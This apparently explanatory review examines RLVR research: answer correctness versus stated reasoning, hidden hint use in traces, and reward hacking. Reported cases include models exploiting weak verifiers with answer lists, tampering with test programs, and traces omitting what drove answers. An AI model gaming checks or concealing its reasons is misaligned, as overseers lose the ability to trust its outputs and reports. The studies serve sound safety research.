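Many of the models in these experiments are small, and even the commercial ones in MATH-Perturb are old by 2026 standards. Golikov and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, along with five openly available models. They rewrote problems from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 in 13 ways that change only their form. For example, they reversed the words, wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid, or alternated its words with those of another problem. Each prompt explained how to decode the text, and the correct answer stayed the same, so this is a stability test.

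GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro handled most of the changes well. Claude refused many of the prompts, which lowers its score but does not show how it would have reasoned. The openly available reasoning models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, and some failed completely on certain changes. Part of this loss may come from trouble decoding the changed problems, since a model has to recover a problem before it can solve it.

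To remove that complication, Golikov and colleagues gave models several unrelated problems in ordinary text and scored only the last. The openly available models, from 7B to 120B, still did worse on that problem than when they were given it alone. The commercial models were less affected. Golikov and colleagues attribute the drop to the reasoning about earlier problems, which stays in the context and distracts the model. They did not test the models before reinforcement learning, so the results do not isolate the effect of the reward, but they do show that failures in small open models are a poor guide to how the strongest commercial models perform.

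The best-known dispute about such failures began in 2025, when researchers at Apple published "The Illusion of Thinking", which reported that reasoning models suffered a "complete accuracy collapse" on puzzles that need many steps. Reasoning models then won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but later research again found them relying on superficial shortcuts, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* The lab of Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, published results similar to Apple's.

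Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were wrong. He attributed them to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and claimed that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem. The article reports no test of this claim, and Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit the results. Golikov and colleagues' results make it more plausible that recent models are robust, but those results are for a slightly earlier model, GPT-5.4, and a different kind of change.

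Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, accepts that newer models do better but explains it differently. He thinks Apple's researchers found the limit on how many steps the models' training had prepared them to follow, and that newer models have a higher limit but mostly have not learned the underlying algorithm. If he is right, GPT-5.5 could solve every puzzle that defeated the earlier models and its accuracy could still collapse on larger ones, so repeating Apple's tests at their original sizes would not decide between the two explanations. Researchers would have to keep making the puzzles larger, while giving the model enough room to write out the whole solution, until accuracy either collapsed again or fell only as fast as occasional mistakes would predict.

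## Correct answers that do not come from the stated reasons

A language model can give a correct answer and a good reason without having used the reason to reach the answer. A pupil does the same if he reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes but writes that he divided the top and bottom by 16. Even a verifier that never makes a mistake will give the model full reward in such a case.

The effect of RLVR on how much answers depend on the trace varies a lot between tasks. Dependence tends to increase when the model needs the written steps to reach the answer. When the model can get the reward without them, the trace may become vague or disappear while the score goes up.

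### Schedules and rising sequences

Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, used two tasks in which every problem has exactly one best solution, so a program can check the solution as well as the final number. In activity scheduling, the model has to find the largest set of activities that don't overlap, as in this simple example:

| Activity | Start | Finish |
|---|---|---|
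| 1 | 09:30 | 11:00 |
| 2 | 10:30 | 12:00 |
| 3 | 11:30 | 13:00 |
| 4 | 12:30 | 14:00 |
| 5 | 09:00 | 10:00 |

The answer is 3, and the only set of that size is activities 5, 2 and 4. The standard method is to sort the activities by finishing time and go down the list, taking each one that doesn't overlap with the last one taken. The other task, longest increasing subsequence, asks for the longest series of rising numbers in a list, read from left to right. In the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, that series is 335, 452, 606, so the answer is again 3.

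Alam and Rastogi trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on each task, rewarding only the final number. They tested it on lists of different lengths from those in training, took 256 outputs per problem, and checked whether the most common answer was correct. On activity scheduling, the share of problems with the correct number rose from about 0.24 to 0.68, and the share with the exact list of activities rose from 0.004 to 0.34. So rewarding the number also taught the model a good deal about finding the activities. But on at least a third of the problems, its most common number was correct and its most common list was not. (Some of those lists may have had the correct activities in the wrong order, which also counted as a failure.)

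On the other task, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after only a few updates and gave little more than its final answer. It got the number right more often than before training, but its exact solutions stayed poor, worse than the untrained model's. Training did not reward it for listing the rows, so it may have stopped working out the correct ones.

In a second run, Alam and Rastogi set aside a tenth of the reward for writing a trace in the required format. The traces stayed long, and the share containing Python code rose from 35% before training to nearly all, but the model did not work through the code to get its answer. Both runs ended with similar accuracy on the numbers and on the exact solutions. The second run also allowed longer outputs, so the runs differed in more than the reward, but their similar accuracy is still good evidence that the long traces contributed very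 little.

To find out what the model was using instead, the researchers tried to predict its answers from simple features of the input, such as the length of the list, how often a number is larger than the one before it, and the results of a few crude search methods. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 when the predictions are perfect and 0 when they are no better than always guessing the average.

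| What the training rewarded | R² |
|---|---|
| No training | −0.002 |
| The number | 0.74 |
| The number and the format | 0.87 |
| The exact sequence | 0.78 |
| The sequence, with partial credit | 0.84 |

The rise from about 0 to 0.74 in the regression shows that training turned erratic answers into systematic ones. Alam and Rastogi take it as a sign that training strengthened heuristics. They may be right, but the rise does not establish this, because a model that always found the true length would also be easy to predict from these features, some of which are decent estimates of that length. The two models trained on the full sequence had values above 0.74 and were much better at finding the exact solution. Better evidence for a shortcut is that the model could often give the length of a sequence it could not identify.

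### Rewarding the whole solution

The models in the last two rows of the table were rewarded for the list itself. On the longest increasing subsequence, this raised the share of problems with the correct list from about 0.08 to 0.42 with the all-or-nothing reward and 0.40 with partial credit. On activity scheduling, the share rose from 0.34 to 0.72 and 0.71, respectively. The models also got the number right somewhat more often.

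Asking for the whole solution is still an outcome reward, since the verifier does not check the trace. It works better because a heuristic is much less likely to satisfy it. With a list of ten activities, there are at most ten possible answers if only the number selected is graded, but over a thousand if the subset itself is graded. In the earlier notation, asking for the whole solution lowers *b*, the success rate of the shortcut, more than it lowers *a*, the success rate of the sound method.

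Yet even these models did not seem to use the reasons they gave. On activity scheduling, their outputs often began with a list meant to be sorted by finishing time, the first step of the standard method. The sorting was exactly right in only about 2% of cases, compared with 0.2% before training and 0.4% after training on the number alone. Alam and Rastogi conclude that the sorting does not reliably determine the final schedule.

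Requiring an exact match is strict, because some sorting mistakes are harmless. In the example above, the correct order is 5, 1, 2, 3, 4. If the model writes 5, 2, 1, 3, 4 and follows the method from there, it still selects 5, 2 and 4. Training on the exact sequence also made the lists partly more accurate, since the longest stretch in the correct order covered 52% of the activities, up from 25% in the untrained model. But harmless mistakes alone can't easily explain the gap between 2% and 72%. The direct test would be to rearrange the model's sorted list and see whether its schedule changed.

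When only the sorting step was rewarded, the model learned to give the sorted list as its final answer, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. Adding the sorting reward to the other two restored the accuracy but didn't improve the sorting. Half the prompts contained a hint that described the correct method, but the hint didn't significantly change the models' accuracy. It probably would have helped a model that was following the method, or trying to.

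These experiments used one main model and two artificial tasks. Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate overall than the main model, and training on the number changed its results in much the same way.

### Cutting the trace short

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured dependence on the trace more directly, on a wider range of tasks. They cut the trace off after each token, made the model answer at that point, and recorded the probability it gave to the answer it had originally reached. If p_k is that probability after k tokens and T is the length of the whole trace, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

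CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. It is the average of each one's KL divergence from their midpoint, so it is zero when they are equal.

Suppose the answer's probability is 5% during the first half of the trace, then jumps to 95% and stays there. With logarithms to base 2, each cut in the first half contributes 0.71 and each later cut contributes 0, so the CIR is about 0.36. If the probability is 95% throughout, the CIR is 0.

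The other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), concerns whether someone else could get the answer from the trace. The researchers deleted the final answer from the trace and gave what was left to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. Then

SR = 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise.

Yu and colleagues point out that a trace can pass this test without containing every step. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one.

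Researchers trained an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from the ReasoningGym collection, which includes matrix operations, small logic puzzles and word sorting. They rewarded only the answer. During training, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Where accuracy improved less, SR fell on 63% of the tasks.

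On matrix tasks, the traces often shrank to a general plan with none of the intermediate matrices. The clearest case was Llama-3.2-3B on futoshiki, a number puzzle. The prompt showed the required format with the placeholder "reasoning process here", and by the end of training the model's entire trace was those words.

About half the tasks moved in the other direction, so the results don't show that RLVR generally weakens the link between traces and answers. Values at the end of training correlated with values at the start (0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR), roughly as one would expect if training mostly preserves the model's existing use of the trace. The 1.5B model ended with low values on both measures for most tasks, while the 7B model's SR generally rose, even though its CIR stayed close to zero on some tasks.

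The CIR can also be low when the answer depends on the trace. Suppose the model works out the answer in the first tenth of the trace and spends the rest checking it. With the same probabilities as before, the CIR is only 0.07, although the answer depends entirely on those first steps. Yu and colleagues interpret a value near zero as meaning that the model has effectively decided on its answer before it writes the trace, but it may instead have decided early in the trace. That could explain some of the low values for longer traces, though not for a trace that consists of a placeholder.

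### Tasks that need no written reasoning

To find out whether the traces were helping, Yu and colleagues trained the same model again with the same tasks and rewards, but with a prompt that made it answer immediately. On tasks where the reasoning version ended with both CIR and SR below 0.15, the version without traces was on average about 5 points more accurate. On the other tasks, the reasoning version was about 18 points more accurate. Because the two runs differed only in the prompt, this is strong evidence that traces contribute little on tasks where both scores are low.

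But it also raises a doubt about whether those tasks are a fair test. One task is to rotate a grid of numbers, for example by 810 degrees. That is two full turns and a quarter turn, so for a grid of four numbers the model only needs to copy each number to its new place. If it can do this without writing anything down, as people can answer 7 × 8 without working it out, its answer needn't depend on the derivation it writes.

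Such a model could still respond to reasons very well. If one number in the grid changed, the same number in its answer would change, and it would pass the stability and sensitivity tests. But it would fail the dependence test, because its answer would not come from the reasons in its trace. So a low CIR is weak evidence about whether the model responds to the facts of the problem. It is better evidence about whether a reader can rely on the trace to learn how the model responds to them.

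However, the defence that these tasks need no written reasoning is only partly right. On eight of the tasks with values near zero, including rotation, accuracy levelled off at about 0.3 with ordinary training but reached 0.5 to 0.63 when the model had first imitated a larger set of worked traces. Written reasoning would therefore have helped on these tasks as a group, but the outcome reward did not lead the model to it, probably because the model hardly ever wrote a useful trace for GRPO to reinforce.

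The outcome reward did make answers depend more on the traces when Yu and colleagues ran the same training on the most difficult level of the MATH problems. Accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. These problems often take several steps that build on one another, and a model that has to write out those steps to get the answer earns more reward by using them.

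But an answer can depend on the trace even when the reasons in the trace are bad. Yu and colleagues print a trace produced after this training, for a problem that asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. In the trace, the model instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), two of which lie outside the region, and calculates ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5.

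The answer is correct but the reasoning is wrong, just as when the pupil strikes out the sixes. A trace like this could score well on both CIR and SR, because the answer may well depend on it and another model could follow it to 4.5. These measures can detect reasons that the model doesn't use or that a reader can't follow, but they can't detect bad reasons.

Even on hard problems, a model may not need its written reasoning if it remembers the answer. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) studied models trained by reinforcement learning on problems that overlapped with their earlier training data. After the reinforcement learning, researchers could read the final answer from the models' internal states well before the reasoning was complete. In about half the cases, the model seemed to settle on the answer first and then write a justification for it, while in the other half it still appeared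 to work the answer out.

### Whether the trace mentions what changed the answer

Researchers can also test for dependence by putting a hint in the prompt, picking out the cases where it changes the model's answer, and checking whether the trace mentions the hint. This is easier than measuring CIR, and they can repeat it at several points during training.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) found that models' stated reasoning often omits factors that influenced their answers. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), which studies models that rate image quality, cites this as evidence that outcome rewards raise accuracy without making the reasoning trace faithful to how the model reached its answer.

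In one of the two kinds of training run described in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) trained the small model Gemma-3-1B on arithmetic problems that came with a sentence reporting a Stanford professor's guess at the answer. The guess was correct 75% of the time, and the model earned a reward only for the correct answer. Accuracy levelled off at around 75%, the score a model would get by always copying the guess. The model followed wrong guesses more often as training went on, but its reasoning traces seldom mentioned the guess.

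Copying the guess earns more reward unless the model's own calculations succeed more than 75% of the time, and copying isn't unreasonable. The problem is that the trace presents the answer as if the model had reached it another way.

Jia and colleagues also changed the value of the hint, for example by doubling it or reversing its sign, either in the prompt or in the trace. If C is how much the model's answer shifts when the value changes in the trace, and P is how much it shifts when the value changes in the prompt, their score is

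(C − P) / (C + P)

The score is positive when the answer depends more on the trace and negative when it depends more directly on the prompt. With ordinary outcome rewards, the score became increasingly negative during training. This applies the dependence test over the course of a run, and the result is clear, although the task was designed to tempt the model.

The other run is closer to normal practice. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary mathematics problems without any hints, and inserted wrong hints only when testing. Among the answers that followed a hint, the share whose traces acknowledged it fell as training went on. Nothing in the training rewarded hiding hints, since there were none to hide, so the decline seems to be a side effect. (A change to how the updates work, with the same reward, largely prevented it.)

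*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that RLVR sometimes makes reasoning traces more useful for monitoring a model, depending on the training data. The improvement came with sharper output probabilities and more attention to the prompt, but not with stronger dependence on the trace. A model can therefore become easier to monitor without relying more on the reasons it writes.

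The measurements are also unreliable. *Lie to Me* (2026) scored the same kinds of hint in two ways. For hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user, a judge model classified 53.9% of traces as faithful, while an automatic pipeline classified 97.3% as faithful. Differences between studies therefore mean little unless the studies scored traces in the same way. Trends within a single run are more reliable because the scoring method stays fixed.

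A hint can also influence a trace that never mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives an example in which a model reinterprets "electrical path" as a physical path that must be kept clear, which supports the hinted answer. The hint changed the reasoning, which may then have led to the answer. A test that looks for mentions of the hint would classify this trace as unfaithful, and a test that cuts the trace short might show that the answer depends on the reasoning. Neither test would detect the real problem, which is that the model changed its reasons to fit the hinted answer.

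### Kambhampati's account of traces

Subbarao Kambhampati goes further than most critics. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that the text before an answer may help a model without its meaning playing any part. He told Quanta Magazine that it works rather like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. The words matter only because they make the right answer more likely to come out. In symbols, for a task T and some added text A,

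P(the model solves T, given T and A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone)

Reinforcement learning trains the model to produce text A that has this effect. The inequality can hold even if A is not a derivation or makes no sense.

The main evidence comes from models trained to solve mazes. Kambhampati's group trained models on mazes paired with step-by-step traces of A*, a standard search algorithm, so that a program could check every step of the models' own traces. The models sometimes produced an invalid trace and then the correct path. The researchers then trained other models on mazes paired with traces from different mazes. These models found correct paths at least as often as the first models. Performance dipped only when the training data mixed correct traces with swapped ones, which suggests that performance depended more on the traces following a consistent pattern than on their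 being meaningful.

The group then applied GRPO with a reward for correct paths. The models solved more mazes, but their traces did not necessarily become more valid. Even models trained on swapped traces improved, while the validity of their traces stayed very low. An outcome reward can therefore raise accuracy without repairing reasoning that is plainly irrelevant to the problem.

The maze experiment does not show that language models' correct answers are usually unconnected to their stated reasons. The maze models produced meaningless traces because researchers trained them to, whereas a language model starts with a great deal of sensible human reasoning to imitate. In Wen and colleagues' training run on mathematics, the share of correct answers that also had correct reasoning rose. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some traces will make sense to a reader, but they think this may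 be an accident of imitating human text and could fade with more outcome-based training.

A related study from the same group found some evidence to the contrary. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on the word problems in GSM8K and used GPT-4o to look for errors in the steps. On problems that both the untrained and the trained model could answer correctly, the trained model produced error-free traces more often, on up to 96% of problems. They also report a rise from 0% to about 85% on problems that only the trained model could solve, but this comparison means little because they counted a trace as coherent only if its answer was correct. GPT-4o was also only 57.8% accurate at classifying errors in a human-labelled sample. Samineni and colleagues warn that steps without local errors may not add up to a valid solution.

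Even if training produces cleaner reasoning steps, the model may not have become better at recognising errors. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B and found that training made the model's outputs more consistent but did not change how it internally represents a planted arithmetic error. However, training had raised the model's accuracy by only 3.3 points, so there may have been little internal change to find.

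The mumbling theory has the most trouble explaining results in which the content of the trace clearly matters. In Amjith and colleagues' experiments, for example, a single planted error more than halved the accuracy of the version trained on ordinary problems. Kambhampati could reply that a flawed step is just a worse prompt. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change an intermediate result and check whether the answer changes by the amount the logic implies, not just whether it gets worse. If a trace reaches 12 and then doubles it, a model that follows the reasoning should answer 26 when the 12 is replaced with 13.

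*Of Chains and Gains* cites a finding that models are less likely to follow a corrupted step in their written reasoning after being trained to reason. This could mean that their answers no longer depend on that reasoning, but a model that noticed and corrected the error would give the same result.

### Small open models and hidden traces

Other researchers share some of these doubts without adopting Kambhampati's theory. Pavel Izmailov of New York University and Anthropic told Quanta Magazine that the chances are "not very high" that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to produce faithful traces. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that training models to write traces makes them more accurate, but that the traces don't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model and much of the text can be removed. She still wants models to reach correct answers for the right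 reasons, so that people can trust those answers when they are hard to check.

A 2025 study of leading open models found that 30% to 60% of the steps in their reasoning traces had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. In 2024, researchers at New York University showed that a model could use strings of dots in place of readable reasoning. Both results describe finished models, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning made answers depend more or less on the stated reasoning.

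Nearly all the before-and-after evidence comes from open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, often on artificial tasks and with short training runs. Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed acknowledged that negative findings about such models may not apply to the newest commercial systems. The largest systems may depend more on their traces, because developers train them on much harder problems, and the MATH result suggests that difficulty matters. But larger models can also do more without writing anything down, which could make them depend less on their traces.

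Outsiders can't settle this by running the same tests on the leading systems, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw traces. When Quanta Magazine asked about OpenAI's proof on the unit distance problem, Sébastien Bubeck said that the company had released the chain of thought and that the model reasons "like a human would". The released text was actually a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Researchers can check whether the argument in a rewritten summary is valid, but they cannot cut the summary short or alter a step to see whether the model's answer would have changed.

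## Answers that satisfy a faulty verifier

Verifiers sometimes reward wrong answers. Suppose a task asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and none of the tests includes a repeated number. A program that sorts the list but drops the repeats will pass. The task gives a reason to keep them, since it asks for all the numbers, but a model earns the same reward either way.

A false positive is a wrong or unwanted output that the verifier accepts, and reward hacking means earning reward through false positives instead of doing the intended task. *Checking the Checkers* points out that what counts as a false positive depends on what the developers want. If they want valid reasoning, a correct answer from flawed steps is also a false positive, as when a model got the area of the square right by using the wrong triangle. The cases below are clearer because the answer itself fails the task.

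Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show how reward and correctness separate. Let p be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts and q the share of those that are false positives. If the verifier accepts every correct output, the share of outputs that are correct is

p(1 − q)

Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 to every correct output and to some wrong ones, and 0 to the rest. Training raises the share of outputs that are rewarded, even if more of those outputs are wrong. For example, suppose that share rises from 40% to 60%, while the proportion of rewarded outputs that are wrong rises from 25% to 60%. The average reward grows by half, but the share of all outputs that are correct falls from 30% to 24%.

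They also produced an extreme case with a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was right about those two digits and wrong about the earlier ones. The researchers first trained the model to imitate a mixture of correct answers, false positives and rejected answers, then trained it with GRPO. By the end, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to test problems, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had made the shortcut easy to find, so the result doesn't show how often reward and correctness diverge this much.

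### Random errors and usable errors

Many verifier errors do much less damage. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct answers that it rejects. If the errors are random, a correct answer earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7, the difference between the two rates. Correct answers still get more reward on average, so training favours them, but the signal is weaker than with a perfect verifier. In theory, the model should learn more slowly when J is between 0 and 1, learn nothing when it is 0 and get worse when it is negative.

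Experiments partly support this. *Checking the Checkers* describes one in which researchers reversed the reward on 40% of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% without the errors. But Qwen2.5's training data may have included MATH-500, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed the reward on only 30% of the questions.

A systematic error is more dangerous because it depends on a property of the output that the model can learn to produce. The same review describes experiments in which Egashira and colleagues planted flaws in a checker for arithmetic problems. The model reached 85.6% accuracy with a sound checker, but only 0.6% when the checker also accepted any output containing a certain word. With a flaw tied to a particular opening word, accuracy was 64.3%, and the model did not exploit a flaw that worked only half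 the time. The damage depended on how much the word improved the chance of reward and how often the model already used it. The reward was therefore teaching the model to respond to words that have nothing to do with whether the arithmetic is correct.

### A rule and a list

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) examines a systematic error in tasks where a model must infer a rule from examples. In the paper's simplest illustration, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. The instructions ask for a short logical rule that covers all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones, and captures the pattern in the trains' features. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. A model could instead answer that train 0 goes east and train 1 goes west.

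People can write the same rule in many equivalent ways, so a verifier can't check an answer by comparing it with a stored one. A common solution, which Helff and colleagues call extensional verification, is to apply the answer to the trains in the problem and check whether it gives the right directions. Both the rule and the list pass this check, but the list gives no reason for any train's direction and implies nothing about a third train.

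To tell the two apart, Helff and colleagues rename the trains without changing their colours or other features. Train 0 becomes t1 and train 1 becomes t2. Under the red-car rule, t1 still goes east, but the list doesn't include a train called t1, so the list fails. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes with the original names and fails with the new ones. They call the method isomorphic perturbation testing because the renamed problem has the same logical structure as the original.

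This applies the stability test to an answer instead of a model. The researchers check one answer twice without querying the model again, so they don't need access to its weights or reasoning trace. But a wrong rule can still pass. "A train goes east if it has no blue car" also passes after renaming, and only a new train, such as one with a green car, would distinguish it from the red-car rule.

### More effort, more rules and more lists

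The full test had 1,000 tasks, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. Helff and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini at three settings for how much it reasons before answering. The last two columns show the share of tasks where it found a rule that also worked with the new names.

| Reasoning effort | Shortcuts | Valid rules, second-hardest level | Valid rules, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 26% | 8% |
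| Medium | 32 | 50% | 23% |
| High | 84 | 74% | 44% |

The breakdown by difficulty adds up to 83 at high effort. On the hardest level, high effort produced about 110 valid rules and 59 shortcuts, so about a third of the answers that passed the weaker check were shortcuts. Some of the shortcuts looked like rules, which makes them harder for a reader to notice.

Helff and colleagues suggest that the model may use some of the extra reasoning to find ways around the task. But extra reasoning also produced many more valid rules. The model may also be submitting rules unchecked at low effort, while at high effort it finds that its rules don't fit and falls back on a shortcut that does. The researchers describe the larger GPT-5 as using shortcuts mainly as a fallback. Such a model may be quite good at recognising that a rule fails. Its fault would then be submitting a shortcut when it could have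 reported that it hadn't found a rule.

### Which models take the shortcut

Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained with RLVR. These are some of their results:

| Model | Trained with RLVR, according to Helff and colleagues | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | presumably | 368 |
| GPT-5 | presumably | 4 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | yes | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | yes | 0 |
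| OLMo-3 7B | yes | 0 |
| Ministral-3 (3B, 8B and 14B) | no | 0 each |
| GPT-4.5 | presumably not | 0 |
| GPT-4o | presumably not | 0 |

The conclusion is too strong, since two of the models that were certainly trained with RLVR took no shortcuts. The comparison between the GPT models is also confounded because they differ in much besides reinforcement learning, and the researchers only presume how OpenAI trained them. GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort either, although its training was the same at every setting. The older models might therefore have taken no shortcuts because they reason so little before answering, rather than because they weren't trained with RLVR.

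Helff and colleagues describe the Ministral models as reasoning models trained without RLVR, which would make them a useful control. The developers' report, *Ministral 3* (2026), makes this description doubtful. Each model size has an instruct version and a reasoning version. The developers trained the reasoning versions with GRPO, first on questions with known answers in mathematics, code and visual reasoning, and then on broader tasks scored by a judge model. The first stage looks like ordinary RLVR. They trained the instruct versions using only imitation and preferences between responses.

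Helff and colleagues don't specify which version of the Ministral models they tested. If it was the reasoning version, three more models took no shortcuts despite apparently having RLVR. If it was the instruct version, the models did not have RLVR, but they aren't reasoning models either. The 14B model wrote about 2,700 tokens per task, compared with 16,000 for OLMo-3 32B, which fits the instruct version better but doesn't settle the matter. Also, only 47% to 61% of the Ministral answers were valid logical code. An answer with broken syntax fails both checks, so it can't count as a shortcut even if it is a list.

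The two OLMo models are a closer comparison, because OLMo-3.1 32B had the same kind of training as OLMo-3 32B but more RLVR. OLMo-3.1 produced 13 shortcuts and OLMo-3 produced none, which suggests that longer training can lead a model to use them.

### Two runs with different verifiers

The best evidence comes from two training runs by Helff and colleagues that differed only in the verifier. Both started from the same 7B OLMo-3 model, which had already learned to write reasoning traces, and lasted about 500 steps on the train tasks. One run rewarded answers that gave the right directions for the original trains, and the other rewarded answers that still worked after renaming. In both runs, the researchers recorded the reward each verifier would have given.

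In the first run, the two rewards rose together until about step 250. After that, the reward from the weaker verifier kept rising while the other levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the second run, they stayed together throughout. Since the starting model, tasks and training procedure were the same, this is good evidence that the weaker verifier caused the shortcut, though only for one model in one artificial domain. The absence of a gap in the second run shows that the model there wasn't submitting lists, but not that it had become better at finding rules.

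Someone who saw only the reward from the weaker verifier would have thought the first run was going well. Moya and colleagues prove that a much fuller record, with every prompt, output, verdict and change to the weights, would not have helped. Nothing in the training depends on whether the accepted answers are correct, so the record would be the same whether all of them were correct or some were false positives. No method that uses only this record can distinguish the two cases.

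A person reading the outputs can spot a list only because she knows that the task asked for a rule, and the verdicts don't contain that information. Renaming the trains adds the same kind of information. In the digit-replacement task, Moya and colleagues added it by auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers and correcting the updates accordingly. With these corrections, the model finished with 95.2% of its answers correct, compared with 2.2% without them.

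### Inherited or amplified

Researchers disagree about where reward hacking comes from. Some think the base model already made the same errors and RLVR only passes them on, while others think RLVR makes them more common. The filter result favours the first view, since at that optimum training leaves the proportions among accepted outputs unchanged.

The two views are compatible if they are about different things. Training can reward a false positive only after the model produces one, so the trained model almost certainly inherits some from the original model. The disagreement is over whether the share of false positives among the rewarded outputs grows during training.

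Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that it did not grow on ordinary programming tasks. The study used MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about a hundred tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems for 400 steps, with five runs that rewarded passing the original tests and five that rewarded passing the extra tests. The two conditions were otherwise the same. Zhang preregistered the main comparison and how to judge it before seeing the results.

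Programs received 8.4 percentage points more reward during training in the runs with the original tests than in the runs with the extra tests. On new problems scored with the extra tests, the models trained with those tests did only 0.20 points better, and Zhang's upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points. False positives made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

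Some of these programs failed the extra tests only because the tests contain mistakes. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that 48% were actually wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. In about 12% of the groups that contained an accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so the update encouraged only false positives.

The models made the same errors before training. Zhang sampled programs from the untrained models and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. For 9 of the 11 persistent errors examined, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these programs as among the trained models' false positives. Sixteen samples per problem from the untrained model were also enough to predict fairly accurately on which problems training would later reward wrong programs (rank correlation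 of 0.80).

Runs of 800 steps on two other small models showed no growth either, although one of those tests could easily have missed a modest increase. All the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the problems were short. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training, which might make more complicated hacks possible.

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), which *Checking the Checkers* summarises, Khalifa and colleagues used an environment where a model could hack the task by tampering with the program that tested its answers. Six models first imitated worked examples, 1.2% of which contained hacking. During reinforcement learning, two of the six, both from the Qwen family, began to hack within 100 steps, and their performance on the real task collapsed. The others hacked little or not at all. When the researchers skipped the imitation stage, two of eight models still learned to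 hack. At its peak, hacking appeared in 80% to 90% of outputs.

Both views explain part of this result. Some models learned the hack from a few examples before reinforcement learning, which then made it far more common. Removing the examples that failed the real task removed this inherited hacking. But most of the models never hacked much, so a flaw in the verifier was not enough by itself to make hacking common.

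### When the share grows

Moya and colleagues derive a condition for the share of false positives to grow. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the average directions of change in the weights that raise the log-probability of correct outputs, false positives and rejected outputs. The share q grows under exact, very small updates when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour false positives over correct ones. The second term is never negative and, for given directions, grows with q, so hacking can reinforce itself.

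In the simplest case, a model has three possible outputs, one of each kind, and a separate adjustable score for each. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so false positives gain share only if they already make up more than half of the accepted outputs. This is the drift described earlier, in which the more likely of two equally rewarded outputs increases its lead.

In a real model, different outputs share weights, so the threshold can be higher or lower than a half. Moya and colleagues simulated simple policies with shared weights. When false positives made up 10% of accepted outputs at the start of training, the policy became more accurate. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

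### Errors that one problem accepts and errors that all accept

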